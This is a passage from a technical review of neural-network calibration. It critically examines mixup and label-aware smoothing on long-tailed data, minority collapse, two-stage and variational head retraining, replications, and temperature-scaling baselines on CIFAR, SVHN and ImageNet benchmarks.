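Zhong and colleagues then changed both stages. In stage one, they used mixup, which trains the network on weighted blends of two images and their labels. In stage two, they updated the batch normalization statistics, because resampling changes the mix of images that the network sees. They also trained the head with label-aware smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with 1 − ε_k and shares ε_k among the other classes. For CIFAR-100-LT, ε_k ranged from 0.4 for the most common class to 0.1 for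 the rarest.

These targets cap the logits. Under cross-entropy, the ideal gap between the correct logit and the others is infinite. With smoothing it is

log((K − 1)(1 − ε_k) / ε_k)

which for K = 100 is 5.0 for the most common class and 6.8 for the rarest. A perfect fit to the training data then gives confidences of 0.6 and 0.9. Common classes get the lower cap because their probabilities had bunched up near 1.

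Starting from LWS on CIFAR-100-LT, the changes had these effects:

| Changes so far | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LWS alone | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| Mixup in stage one | 44.2% | 22.5% |
| Updated batch normalization | 45.3% | 22.2% |
| Label-aware smoothing in stage two | 47.0% | 4.83% |

Both the features and the head matter here. Mixup in stage one changed the features that the final head receives and removed more than a third of the error. Smoothing in stage two removed most of the rest with those features frozen, although the full method also lets the rows change direction, so smoothing may not account for all of that reduction. Reweighting the loss by class size in stage two, which leaves the ideal logit gap infinite, gave an ECE of 20.2%. These are all raw ECEs, so temperature scaling might have achieved some of the same improvement.

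Mixup in stage one also made the rows of the final head more even in length, including with cRT, which trains a new head. Row lengths therefore depend partly on the features and not only on how often each class appears when the head is trained.

The amount of smoothing has to suit the dataset. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs, the full method was underconfident and had an ECE of 7.67%. Mixup followed by cRT, without smoothing, had an ECE of 1.79% but slightly lower accuracy.

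### Minority collapse

Unbalanced training can also make the rows of rare classes nearly identical. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied a simplified network in which each training example's feature vector can take any value, subject to limits on the average squared length of the features and of the rows. They gave each common class R times as many examples as each rare class. In their numerical solutions, the angles between the rare classes' rows shrank as R grew, and above some finite R the rows became identical, which they called minority collapse. They also proved that the differences between these rows go to zero as R goes to infinity.

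They then found the same collapse in real networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on seven common and three rare classes, it occurred at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. At those ratios, a rare class has only one or two training images. With stronger weight decay, the collapse occurred at a lower R.

If three classes share a row, they always receive equal probabilities, so none of them can exceed 1/3. The network can't distinguish the three, but it isn't overconfident in choosing among them, so this is mainly a refinement error. The network can be overconfident when it misclassifies a rare-class image as a common class, as it did with many test images at R = 1,000.

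Minority collapse can spread from the head to the features. The gradient with respect to z is the sum of the head's weight rows, each multiplied by p_k − y_k. When several rare classes have identical rows, this gradient is the same whichever of them is correct, so training no longer pushes their features apart. If their features have merged, a new head can't separate these classes.

Fang and colleagues reduced the collapse by repeating rare examples during joint training. In one experiment, they trained a VGG11, an older convolutional network, on FashionMNIST with five common and five rare classes at R = 1,000. Accuracy on the rare classes rose from 20.3% to 57.2% at the best of four repetition rates. Repeating the rare examples 1,000 times, which fully balanced the classes, never gave the best test accuracy.

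The theory may not describe ordinary long-tailed datasets well. If most classes are rare and their rows have merged, those rows should lie close to the average row. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) found instead that the rows of rare classes lie further from the average than those of common classes, and the relationship was strong on the plant dataset Pl@ntNet-300K.

The result also fits poorly with the idea that common classes have longer rows. The cross-entropy gradients of all the rows add up to zero, so gradient descent leaves the average row where it started, and weight decay shrinks it. A row's distance from the average should therefore be close to its length. Common classes often have longer rows, but probably not always.

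Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn too little about rare classes or fit their few examples too closely. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks learn too little. They show that shortening a class's row in the head implies a more diffuse distribution of features for that class, and conclude that the features underfit rare classes. But a short row would have this effect whatever made it short, so the argument doesn't show that the features are at fault. Their own fix acts on the head, forcing rows during retraining to be at least as long for rarer classes as for more common ones.

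### Later calibration results on long-tailed data

A correction fitted to unbalanced held-out data mostly reflects the common classes. Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, found that networks trained on long-tailed data are more overconfident for common classes, and that temperature scaling fitted to such data transfers poorly to balanced test data. They gave rare-class examples larger weights during calibration. To estimate those weights, they modelled each class's features as a Gaussian and used statistics from common classes to help estimate those of rare ones.

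A low ECE can hide errors in individual classes. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a network on CIFAR-10-LT from 9.35% to 3.42%. The class-wise error, which compares probability with frequency for each class and averages over the classes, fell only from 2.22% to 1.84%. Ordinary label smoothing left a higher ECE, 5.00%, but a lower class-wise error, 1.47%. A single temperature would not correct the remaining class-wise error if it came from favouring some classes over others.

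More flexible corrections don't always help. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration on ImageNet-LT was worse with some post-hoc methods than with no correction. Feature clipping, which changes the features z but not the head, ranked second in most of the paper's long-tailed tests.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports ECEs between 0.56% and 3.63% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, far below the 13.7% that Zhong and colleagues measured after joint training. It lists the dataset with corrupted images and sketches as a test of robustness, which suggests that the test set was unbalanced rather than the training set. If so, we can learn little from these low ECEs about heads trained on unbalanced data.

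### Overconfidence on balanced data

When all classes have the same number of examples, no row of the head's weight matrix gets extra pulls from a larger class. Fang and colleagues proved that, in this case, the best solution for their simplified network has rows of equal length with equal angles between them. But the network that Zhong and colleagues trained on balanced CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 12.2%.

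Rows of equal length can still all be too long, which raises confidence without favouring any class. A single temperature worked well in Guo and colleagues' tests on images, which also suggests that the rows didn't differ much in length, because large differences should have given class-by-class adjustment an advantage. Small differences can remain, since real networks need not reach the ideal solution and some classes are harder than others. But these differences mainly move probability from one class to another, while the typical error on balanced data is too much confidence in whichever class the network predicts.

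## Retraining the head on frozen features

On balanced data, training the head and the features together may be one cause of overconfidence. The two-stage scheme that Kang and colleagues applied to long-tailed data can test this because it trains the final head separately. Jordahn and Olmos ran the test on the standard versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They trained a new head on the frozen features of an ordinarily trained network and measured a much lower ECE. They conclude that joint training is "one of the main drivers" of poor calibration in over-parametrized networks, which have more than enough weights to fit their training data.

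### The two stages

Two-stage training (TST) has four steps:

1. Train the whole network jointly with cross-entropy, and use the loss on held-out validation images to decide when to stop.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, which means the convolutional layers of a Wide ResNet or the attention layers of a ViT.
3. Replace the head with a new one that has random weights.
4. Train the new head with cross-entropy on the same training images, and again use the validation loss to decide when to stop.

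Unlike fine-tuning after pretraining, which usually brings in new data, TST uses the same data in both stages, so any improvement must come from the training procedure. Jordahn and Olmos also distinguish TST from linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on frozen features, because their new head contains a nonlinear layer.

Their main network was a WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic number of filters. Its extractor outputs 640 features. They trained it for up to 600 epochs with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They held out 15% of the training images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 5% of those of CIFAR-100, for validation. The second stage used the same optimizer and learning rate for at most 40 epochs, and usually needed far fewer.

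The new head has three fully connected layers. For a chosen width d, the sizes of the vectors are

640 → 3d → d → K

The last hidden vector, h, has length d. A ReLU follows only the first layer, so the second and third layers combine into a single matrix. If d is at least K, the head can therefore compute the same functions as a network with one hidden layer of 3d units. With d = 128 and ten classes, the head has about 296,000 weights, while a single linear layer on the same features would have 6,400. Jordahn and Olmos tried six values of d between 2 and 512, and the ECE varied with d.

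In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Jordahn and Olmos gave the new head the same structure as the old one. Accuracy was 91.41% with joint training and 91.61% after retraining. They also computed the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. After retraining, fewer predictions had an entropy near zero.

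They then plotted the last hidden vectors with t-SNE, a method that maps vectors onto a plane and tries to keep similar ones close together. After retraining, the most uncertain images lay mostly where the clusters of different classes met. Before retraining, the uncertain images showed little of this pattern. A well-calibrated network should be unsure about images that resemble two classes, so the change is a good sign. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the maps are only suggestive.

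### Results on familiar data

In the main experiments, Jordahn and Olmos trained one Wide ResNet per dataset and then retrained its head from ten random starts. The TST figures are averages over those ten heads:

| Dataset and measure | Joint training | Joint training, then temperature scaling | TST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 5.88% | 4.4% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-10, test cross-entropy | 0.494 | 0.297 | 0.248 |
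| CIFAR-100, ECE | 21.74% | 15.24% | 7.07% |
| CIFAR-100, test cross-entropy | 2.259 | 1.371 | 1.133 |
| SVHN, ECE | 3.48% | 1.88% | 0.43% |
| SVHN, test cross-entropy | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.184 |

TST cut the ECE by 63% on CIFAR-10, 67% on CIFAR-100 and 88% on SVHN. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, from 92.53% to 92.59%, 71.56% to 71.26% and 95.07% to 95.10% respectively. Cross-entropy also fell, which rules out anything like the constant-confidence trick. The frozen features evidently contained enough information for a head to give better probabilities than the original head did.

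The result also held for a small ViT, with about 9.5 million parameters, that Jordahn and Olmos trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its ECE fell from 13.71% to 1.78%, its test cross-entropy from 1.175 to 0.545, and its accuracy from 82.56% to 82.3%. The ViTs in the original ViT paper have at least 80 million parameters, which helps explain the small model's modest accuracy.

They also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 82.1% to 16.7%. On SVHN it fell only from 26.6% to 25.0%, with a standard error of 9.6 points. A single bin can contain very few images, so this measure is much noisier than ECE.

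The ECE also varied between retraining runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard error of the average was 0.35 points, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 1.1 points. This is small compared with the 3.7-point improvement. But the experiment used only one jointly trained network per dataset, so it can't show how much the improvement depends on that particular network's features.

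The temperature-scaled networks are a weak baseline. Their ECE on CIFAR-100 is 15.24%, far above the 1.26% that Guo and colleagues reached with temperature scaling on a ResNet-110, or the 3.42% that Mukhoti and colleagues reached on a ResNet-50. The networks differ, but an error this large suggests that the fitted temperature was far from the best one. TST's advantage over a well-chosen temperature is probably smaller than the table suggests.

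Jordahn and Olmos doubt that TST is simply a way to prevent overfitting. Such a method should raise the loss on training images while lowering it on test images, but TST lowered both. On CIFAR-100, the training loss fell from 0.116 to 0.089.

This argument calls for caution because temperature scaling also lowered the CIFAR-100 training loss, to 0.074, although reducing confidence should raise the loss on images that a network has already fitted well. Perhaps the training figures include the images held out for validation. If those 5% had the same average loss as the test images, 2.26, they would contribute 0.113 of the 0.116 measured after joint training. The loss on the remaining images would then have risen from close to zero after joint training to about 0.03 after TST, as one would expect from a method that reduces overfitting.

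### Why freezing the features might help

Jordahn and Olmos suggest that freezing the extractor makes the network less flexible. When the extractor and head are trained jointly, they can together push each training image further from the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie. This lowers the training loss without improving accuracy. They hypothesize that a head on frozen features "cannot move data points arbitrarily far from decision boundaries".

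For a head with one linear layer and no added constants, this is literally true. The distance from the features z to the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is

(w_1 − w_2) · z / ‖w_1 − w_2‖

which can never exceed the length of z. If z is fixed, so is the limit. An extractor that is still training can raise the limit by making z longer.

Confidence, however, depends on the gap between the logits, which is this distance multiplied by ‖w_1 − w_2‖. The rows of a head trained on frozen features can still grow longer, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. The three-layer head also has a hidden layer that can change h even though z is fixed. Freezing the features therefore removes only one of the ways the logits can grow, so when the second stage of training stops may also matter.

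The ECE results fit the hypothesis but don't test it directly. A direct test would measure the lengths of z and of the head's rows, along with the distances to the boundary, in both stages, and check whether the distances account for the change in confidence.

### The variational version

If images end up too far from the boundary, one remedy is to restrict the last hidden vector directly. Jordahn and Olmos do this in variational two-stage training (V-TST), which changes only the second stage. The head no longer computes one vector h for each image x. It computes a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate, using a separate pair of layers for each, and draws h at random from the Gaussian distribution

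q(h|x) = N(μ(x), σ(x)²)

The final layer then turns the drawn h into class probabilities p(y|h).

The method also assumes a prior for h, a distribution that holds before anyone sees the image. The prior p(h) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1 in every coordinate, and it is the same for all images and all classes. Under this model, the log probability of a label y is

log p(y) = log ∫ p(y|h) p(h) dh

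Multiplying and dividing by q(h|x) inside the integral turns it into an average over draws from q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives the lower bound

log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y|h)] − KL(q(h|x) ‖ p(h))

Training maximizes the right-hand side. Its first term is the log probability of the correct label, averaged over draws of h. This is ordinary cross-entropy with the sign reversed, except that the head classifies noisy draws of h. In practice, one draw per image at each training step is enough. The head computes each draw as h = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so that gradients can pass through to μ and σ.

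The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q(h|x) lies from the prior. For Gaussians it is a sum over the coordinates of h:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero penalty. Moving the mean to 3 adds 4.5, and shrinking the spread to 0.1 adds 1.8. The head is therefore penalized for placing images far from the origin and for removing the noise.

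The penalty for removing noise also makes it harder to offset a shorter h with longer weights in the final layer, which an ordinary head can do freely. With V-TST, longer weights amplify the noise unless σ shrinks too, and shrinking σ increases the penalty.

Jordahn and Olmos divide the KL term by d because it otherwise dominated the cross-entropy. The training objective is then no longer a true lower bound on log p(y), and they call the loss "ELBO-like", after the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The division also weakens the prior considerably. With ten equally common classes, the true bound implies that the average cross-entropy plus the average KL is at least log 10 = 2.30, so a head that fits every label perfectly must have an average KL of at least 2.30. Dividing by d = 128 reduces that minimum to 0.018.

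To classify an image, the network draws m vectors h, computes the class probabilities for each and averages them. Suppose only two classes are plausible and their logits differ by 4 at the mean of h, which gives a confidence of 0.982. If three draws give gaps of 1, 4 and 7, the confidences are 0.731, 0.982 and 0.999, and their average is 0.904. If the gaps are 9, 12 and 15, the average stays above 0.999. The noise lowers confidence mainly for images near a decision boundary, while a temperature scales every logit by the same factor.

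The averaging takes little compute because the network computes μ and σ once and repeats only the final layer. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.4 seconds with 100 draws, compared with 0.9 seconds for TST.

With ten draws, V-TST compares with TST as follows:

| Network and dataset | TST, ECE | V-TST, ECE | TST, test cross-entropy | V-TST, test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.18% | 1.27% | 0.248 | 0.262 |
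| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 7.07% | 5.83% | 1.133 | 1.202 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.43% | 0.47% | 0.184 | 0.220 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 1.78% | 1.23% | 0.545 | 0.564 |

V-TST has the lower ECE in three of the four cases, and on SVHN the difference is within the noise. But its cross-entropy is higher in all four, probably because the random noise in h obscures some of the information that separates one image from another. V-TST therefore brings confidence closer to accuracy on average without giving better probabilities overall.

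More draws can improve or worsen calibration. On CIFAR-10 with d = 128, going from one draw to ten lowered the ECE from 2.82% to 1.27% and raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.6%. With d = 8, accuracy also rose, from 88.3% to 92.2%, but the ECE rose from 7.1% to 12.9%. Averaging over draws tends to lower confidence, so it helps the calibration of an overconfident network and harms that of an underconfident one. The head with d = 8 was probably already underconfident with one draw.

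### The larger head, trained jointly

The new head is larger than the one it replaces, so the extra layers might have improved calibration by themselves. To check this, Jordahn and Olmos attached the new heads to the Wide ResNet from the start and trained everything jointly on CIFAR-10. With d = 32 throughout, the results were:

| Head | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Joint | 91.41% | 6.74% |
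| Three layers | TST | 92.51% | 2.51% |
| Variational, ten draws | Joint | 92.16% | 4.72% |
| Variational, ten draws | V-TST | 92.52% | 1.68% |

The original network had an ECE of 5.88%, so the larger head did not help when trained jointly with the features. The variational head helped somewhat, which suggests that the noise and the prior limit overconfidence in joint training too. But training the head separately made a bigger difference than the noise and the prior.

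The comparison supports the claim against joint training, but each jointly trained figure comes from a single run. The features also differ between the rows, because the extractor learned them with the new, larger head in the joint runs and with the original head in the two-stage runs. Some of the gap could therefore come from the larger head's effect on the features.

### A small network that does not overfit

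Jordahn and Olmos expected TST to help only over-parametrized networks. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network of two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Its training and test accuracy were almost identical, so it was not overfitting, and its ECE was only 1.04%. TST lowered the ECE to 0.76% but lowered the accuracy from 72.48% to 70.77%. The most accurate form of V-TST raised the accuracy to 75.95% and the ECE to 3.27%.

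A drop of 0.28 points is hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of the TST figure is 0.17 points. The drop also comes from the best of five head widths, and with the other four, TST raised the ECE to between 2.4% and 3.9%. The small network therefore gives no good evidence that TST improves calibration without overfitting, which is what Jordahn and Olmos expected.

The same runs count against a stronger version of their claim, that joint training is necessary for miscalibration. With d = 256, retraining only the head on frozen features raised the accuracy to 74.9% and lowered the cross-entropy on both training and test images, but it also raised the ECE from 1.04% to 3.9%.

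This may be because about 95% of the small network's 62,000 parameters are in the fully connected layers, which Jordahn and Olmos count as the head. Freezing the convolutional layers therefore removes little of the network's flexibility, and a wide new head can add far more than freezing removes. In a WRN-28-10, nearly all the parameters are in the convolutional layers, so freezing them removes most of the flexibility.

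### The 2025 replication

Khodaverdian, Banzuzi and Deckenbach (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers*, repeated the main experiments. They found that most results replicated, with slight deviations on CIFAR-100, and that two-stage training also worked with other architectures.

The code repository for a course-project version of the study, JohannaDK's *A Replication Study of Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers*, describes experiments with the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the small convolutional network, and a pretrained ViT fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, for which TST had raised the ECE in the original paper. The listed experiments do not include training on SVHN, where the original ECE had fallen by the largest proportion. The project also added a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network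 designed to achieve high accuracy with little computation.

JohannaDK concludes that the two methods improve calibration regardless of architecture, but could not fully replicate the CIFAR-100 results for the Wide ResNet. This matters because CIFAR-100 had by far the largest initial ECE and the largest improvement in percentage points. The project also found that the width of the last hidden vector and the number of layers in the new head can greatly change the results. Drawing more samples of h during V-TST training did not improve calibration.

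Khodaverdian and colleagues then combined two-stage training with other methods for reducing overconfidence, and obtained further improvements with label smoothing and with L2 regularization, the penalty behind weight decay. Both methods limit the growth of the logits. The further improvements suggest that separating the two stages does not remove all the causes of overconfidence.

Focal loss helped most clearly when used to train the first-stage network. According to JohannaDK, combining focal loss with two-stage training did not always improve calibration, but using focal loss in the first stage and cross-entropy in the second gave better calibration than using cross-entropy in both. The second stage discards the first-stage head, so focal loss in the first stage can affect the final network only through the frozen features. Retraining the head can correct much of the overconfidence from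 joint training, but the new head's calibration still depends on the loss used to train the features.

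## What the retraining experiments isolate

In Jordahn and Olmos's experiments, a new head on frozen features was much better calibrated than the head that had trained alongside those features. The new head also trained for far fewer steps, had more layers and probably produced smaller logits, so the result doesn't show that joint training harmed the old head's calibration. The result may also depend on the networks and datasets tested.

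### A head that has barely trained

Jordahn and Olmos report that the Wide ResNet's new head reached its best validation loss after 1.167 epochs, on average across the three datasets. JohannaDK's example command for the first stage uses batches of 256 images. At that batch size, 1.167 epochs on CIFAR-10 is about 200 steps, while 600 epochs of joint training is about 100,000. Adam rarely changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so 200 steps at a rate of 0.0001 can move it by about 0.02. In a layer with 640 inputs, common random initializations produce weights of up to about 0.04. The new head was therefore still fairly close to its random starting point.

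Such a head can be accurate because the extractor has already separated the classes, and well calibrated because its logits have not had time to grow. A simple model from Berta and colleagues shows how this could happen. Two equally common classes have Gaussian features with opposite means and the same covariance, and a linear head turns the features into a single logit. Let μ be the average logit for the first class and s the standard deviation of the logit within a class. The error rate depends only on the ratio μ/s, and the head is perfectly calibrated when

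s = 2μ/s

Lengthening the head's weight vector multiplies μ and s by the same factor, which raises the left side and does not change the right side. If μ/s = 1, the error rate is 16% and the head is calibrated at s = 2. It is underconfident at s = 1 and overconfident at s = 4.

In this model, if a head starts with small weights, they reach the calibrated length before the head becomes overconfident. If their direction has settled by then, the validation loss is lowest at that length. Stopping training there has the same effect as temperature scaling and also requires held-out images.

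In joint training, any single stopping time is a compromise between the features and the confidence. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its refinement error was still falling after the validation loss had reached its minimum. The features needed more training at that point, but the network was already overconfident.

Jordahn and Olmos could accept all this and keep much of their conclusion. Joint training would still cause overconfidence, but only because it trains the head for the hundreds of epochs the features need, when the head needs only a few. This explanation would not require the features and head to adapt to each other harmfully.

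If only the length of the head's training mattered, stopping the head early during joint training should work as well. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Wang and Zhang's method, which gradually freezes the top layers while the lower ones continue to train, on Wide ResNets. The raw ECE fell from 6.38% to 4.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.63% to 13.74% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 3.32% to 3.49% on SVHN. Most of the error remained, perhaps because the features can keep growing after the head has stopped.

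The variational head is weaker evidence. It took 10.33 epochs on average to reach its best validation loss, almost nine times as long as the plain head, and usually had a lower ECE. But its noise and prior also limit confidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time.

It is also unclear when the old head stopped training. Jordahn and Olmos used the validation loss to stop joint training too, yet their CIFAR-100 network had a test loss of 2.26, which temperature scaling cut to 1.37. A network stopped at its lowest validation loss would not normally be so overconfident. If joint training ran well past that point, some of the new head's advantage comes from stopping at a better time.

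### The size of the head

Jordahn and Olmos tried several widths d for the last hidden layer of the new head. These are the ECEs for all but the narrowest, which had only two units and lost much of the accuracy:

| Width d | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, SVHN | ViT, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.11% | 9.34% | 0.86% | 4.91% |
| 32 | 2.51% | 11.97% | 0.82% | 1.78% |
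| 128 | 2.18% | 9.41% | 0.43% | 3.87% |
| 256 | 2.93% | 8.88% | 1.43% | 7.03% |
| 512 | 4.04% | 7.07% | 2.26% | 9.04% |
| Joint training, original head | 5.88% | 21.74% | 3.48% | 13.71% |

Their main results use widths of 128, 512, 128 and 32, in column order. They call these the "best-performing configurations" but don't say which performance measure they used. No single test measure explains all four choices. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet had its lowest ECE at d = 8, but with lower accuracy than at d = 128. For the ViT, d = 32 had the lowest ECE, although d = 128 had higher accuracy and a lower test loss. If they chose the widths using test results, the reported ECEs are somewhat too low.

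Selecting the width can't explain the whole improvement, since every width in the table has a lower ECE than joint training. A fixed width of 128 would have given 9.41% instead of 7.07% on CIFAR-100, and 3.87% instead of 1.78% for the ViT. Both are still less than half the ECE of the jointly trained networks.

Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement either, because the larger heads did not help when trained jointly with the features. For example, joint training with the d = 128 head gave an ECE of 6.87% on CIFAR-10.

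The size of the head still matters, possibly because it affects the stopping time. With d = 512 and ten classes, the head has about 1.8 million weights, over 100 times as many as with d = 8. Adam moves each weight by a similar amount per step, so a wider head can change its logits faster. If training checks the validation loss only once per epoch, a wide head may already be overconfident at the first check. Consistent with this, the CIFAR-10 test loss rose from 0.248 at d = 128 to 0.283 at d = 512 while accuracy stayed at 92.59%. CIFAR-100 shows the opposite trend from d = 32 upwards, probably because a narrow layer has trouble representing 100 classes.

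Jordahn and Olmos had only one jointly trained network per dataset. Ni and colleagues provide a partial check because they trained the same Wide ResNet with the same optimizer, learning rate and validation split. Their raw ECEs were 6.38%, 21.63% and 3.32%, within 0.5 points of the originals on every dataset, so the jointly trained network's overconfidence seems stable. This is weaker evidence of how much TST's results would vary with different features. JohannaDK could not fully reproduce the CIFAR-100 result.

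### How much a single temperature can repair

If the old head's main fault was the overall scale of its logits, a temperature should repair it about as well as a new head does. Jordahn and Olmos found temperature scaling much less effective, but Ni and colleagues got very different results with the same type of network:

| Dataset | TST, Jordahn and Olmos | Temperature scaling, Jordahn and Olmos | Temperature scaling, Ni and colleagues |
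|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.18% | 4.4% | 1.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.07% | 15.24% | 3.10% |
| SVHN | 0.43% | 1.88% | 0.72% |

Temperature scaling removed 25% to 46% of the raw ECE in the first study and 78% to 86% in the second. It fits only one number, but with the better baseline it outperforms retraining the head on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and does slightly worse on SVHN.

The comparison isn't exact, because Ni and colleagues applied temperature scaling to networks they had trained themselves but copied the TST figures for these datasets from the original paper. They also used 15 bins, while Jordahn and Olmos used 10. More bins tend to raise the measured ECE slightly, which would make temperature scaling look slightly worse here. The accuracy of Ni and colleagues' networks was 1.2 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.8 points lower on CIFAR-100 and almost the same on SVHN. These differences are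 too small to explain the fivefold difference between the two studies in ECE after temperature scaling on CIFAR-100.

A poorly fitted temperature is a more likely reason. Jordahn and Olmos don't describe how they chose T. When T minimizes the held-out loss, the mean logit weighted by predicted probability equals the logit of the correct class, with both averaged over the images. A network that is still about 15 points overconfident puts too much weight on its largest logits, so a higher T would lower the loss further.

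Berta and colleagues found that most existing implementations of temperature scaling fit the temperature T with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, and that its step size sometimes led to worse temperatures. The loss is convex in 1/T, so they find the minimum by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the point where the derivative is zero. In their benchmark, bisection matched or improved on the test loss of four existing implementations.

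Temperature scaling removes most of the old network's ECE without changing the direction of any weight vector, so most of that ECE must have come from the vectors' common scale. TST's new head probably has a lower ECE mainly because its logits are smaller, and on CIFAR-100 they may still be too large.

Excess scale and joint training are compatible explanations, since joint training could cause the excess scale. TST also reduces calibration error without fitting a temperature, which is some evidence about how the excess arises. But the strong baseline weakens the idea that the old head had learned poor boundaries between classes and needed replacing.

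Comparing cross-entropy could show whether the new head has any advantage beyond scale. TST had a lower test loss than temperature scaling on all three datasets, but that comparison used the weak temperature fit, and a better temperature might close the gap. Ni and colleagues report only accuracy and calibration errors for the scaled networks, not cross-entropy.

### The fall in training loss

The fall in training loss that Jordahn and Olmos cite as evidence that TST does more than prevent overfitting also appeared with temperature scaling, and not only on CIFAR-100:

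| Dataset | Joint training | Temperature scaling | TST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.104 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.116 | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| SVHN | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.044 |

On two of the three datasets, temperature scaling lowered the training loss more than TST did, although it changes only one number and cannot add any information about the images.

The loss can fall this way only if the figures include some images that the network misclassified. These could be held-out images or training images that random alterations had made harder. A method that only reduces overconfidence can then lower this "training" loss, so the fall doesn't distinguish TST from a regularizer. In the same paper, Jordahn and Olmos group TST with focal loss among implicit regularization methods, which restrain a network through the way it trains.

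### Networks that retraining made worse

Ni and colleagues also ran TST and its variational version, V-TST, on other networks and larger datasets. ViT-B/16 is a standard medium-sized ViT that cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Network and dataset | Joint training, ECE | TST, ECE | V-TST, ECE | Accuracy, joint training to TST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 4.38% | 6.18% | 5.75% | 60.53% to 59.96% |
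| ResNet-101, Tiny-ImageNet | 2.50% | 6.01% | 2.91% | 62.05% to 61.49% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 1.75% | 1.09% | 1.49% | 92.67% to 92.10% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.74% | 4.38% | 2.01% | 81.85% to 81.04% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a new head raised the ECE by 41% for the ResNet-50 and more than doubled it for the ResNet-101. Training the head separately therefore doesn't always improve calibration. Jordahn and Olmos limit their claim to over-parametrized networks, but that doesn't exclude these cases, since a ResNet-101 has tens of millions of weights and Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images.

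The ResNets had much less calibration error to remove than the original Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Ni and colleagues trained them with stochastic gradient descent at a starting learning rate of 0.1, and their raw ECEs were already below 5%. In Jordahn and Olmos's own tests, retraining also tended to harm the small network, whose ECE started at 1.04%. Perhaps a new head has its own calibration error, set by its width and stopping time. If so, replacing the old head would help when the old error was larger than the new one and hurt when it was smaller.

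Another possible explanation is the fixed width of the new head. Ni and colleagues set d to 128, which restricts the combinations of logits the head can produce for Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. On CIFAR-100, a width of 512 had worked better than 128. But they report using 128 throughout, including on ImageNet, where TST lowered the ECE despite the 1,000 classes, so the bottleneck can't be the only problem.

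The ECE doesn't show whether the retrained ResNets were overconfident or underconfident. Underconfidence would suggest that training of the new head stopped too early, and overconfidence that its logits grew too large even on frozen features.

### A similar puzzle in group robustness

Researchers who study group robustness have faced a similar question about retrained heads. They want a classifier to work for every group in the data, including rare ones. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network may rely on the background and misclassify a waterbird on land. Researchers usually measure worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any group.

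Retraining only the last layer on held-out images can raise this accuracy. Earlier work found gains even when the held-out set seemed to have the same imbalance between groups as the training set, which suggested that the retraining itself helped. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested why.

Neural collapse was the first suspected reason why retraining the head on held-out images helps, but the evidence went against it. Neural collapse is the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point late in training. Under this hypothesis, common groups would dominate those points and bias the original head. The features of held-out images would not have collapsed, so a new head could find a fairer, maximum-margin boundary. In the experiments, the features did not collapse during training of the usual length, or even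 when training ran more than three times as long. The smallest margin in a group was also a poor predictor of accuracy on that group.

Hill and colleagues then controlled the balance between groups in both stages. They also gave the ordinary network the held-out data, so that both methods used the same number of examples. Retraining produced significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They concluded that most of the earlier gains came from better-balanced data, or from weighting the loss in a way that had the same effect.

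This explanation doesn't apply to TST, because TST retrains the head on the images it was first trained on, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equal numbers of images in each class. Hill and colleagues did not measure calibration, and worst-group accuracy doesn't change when all the logits shrink by the same factor. Retraining could therefore improve calibration without changing worst-group accuracy.

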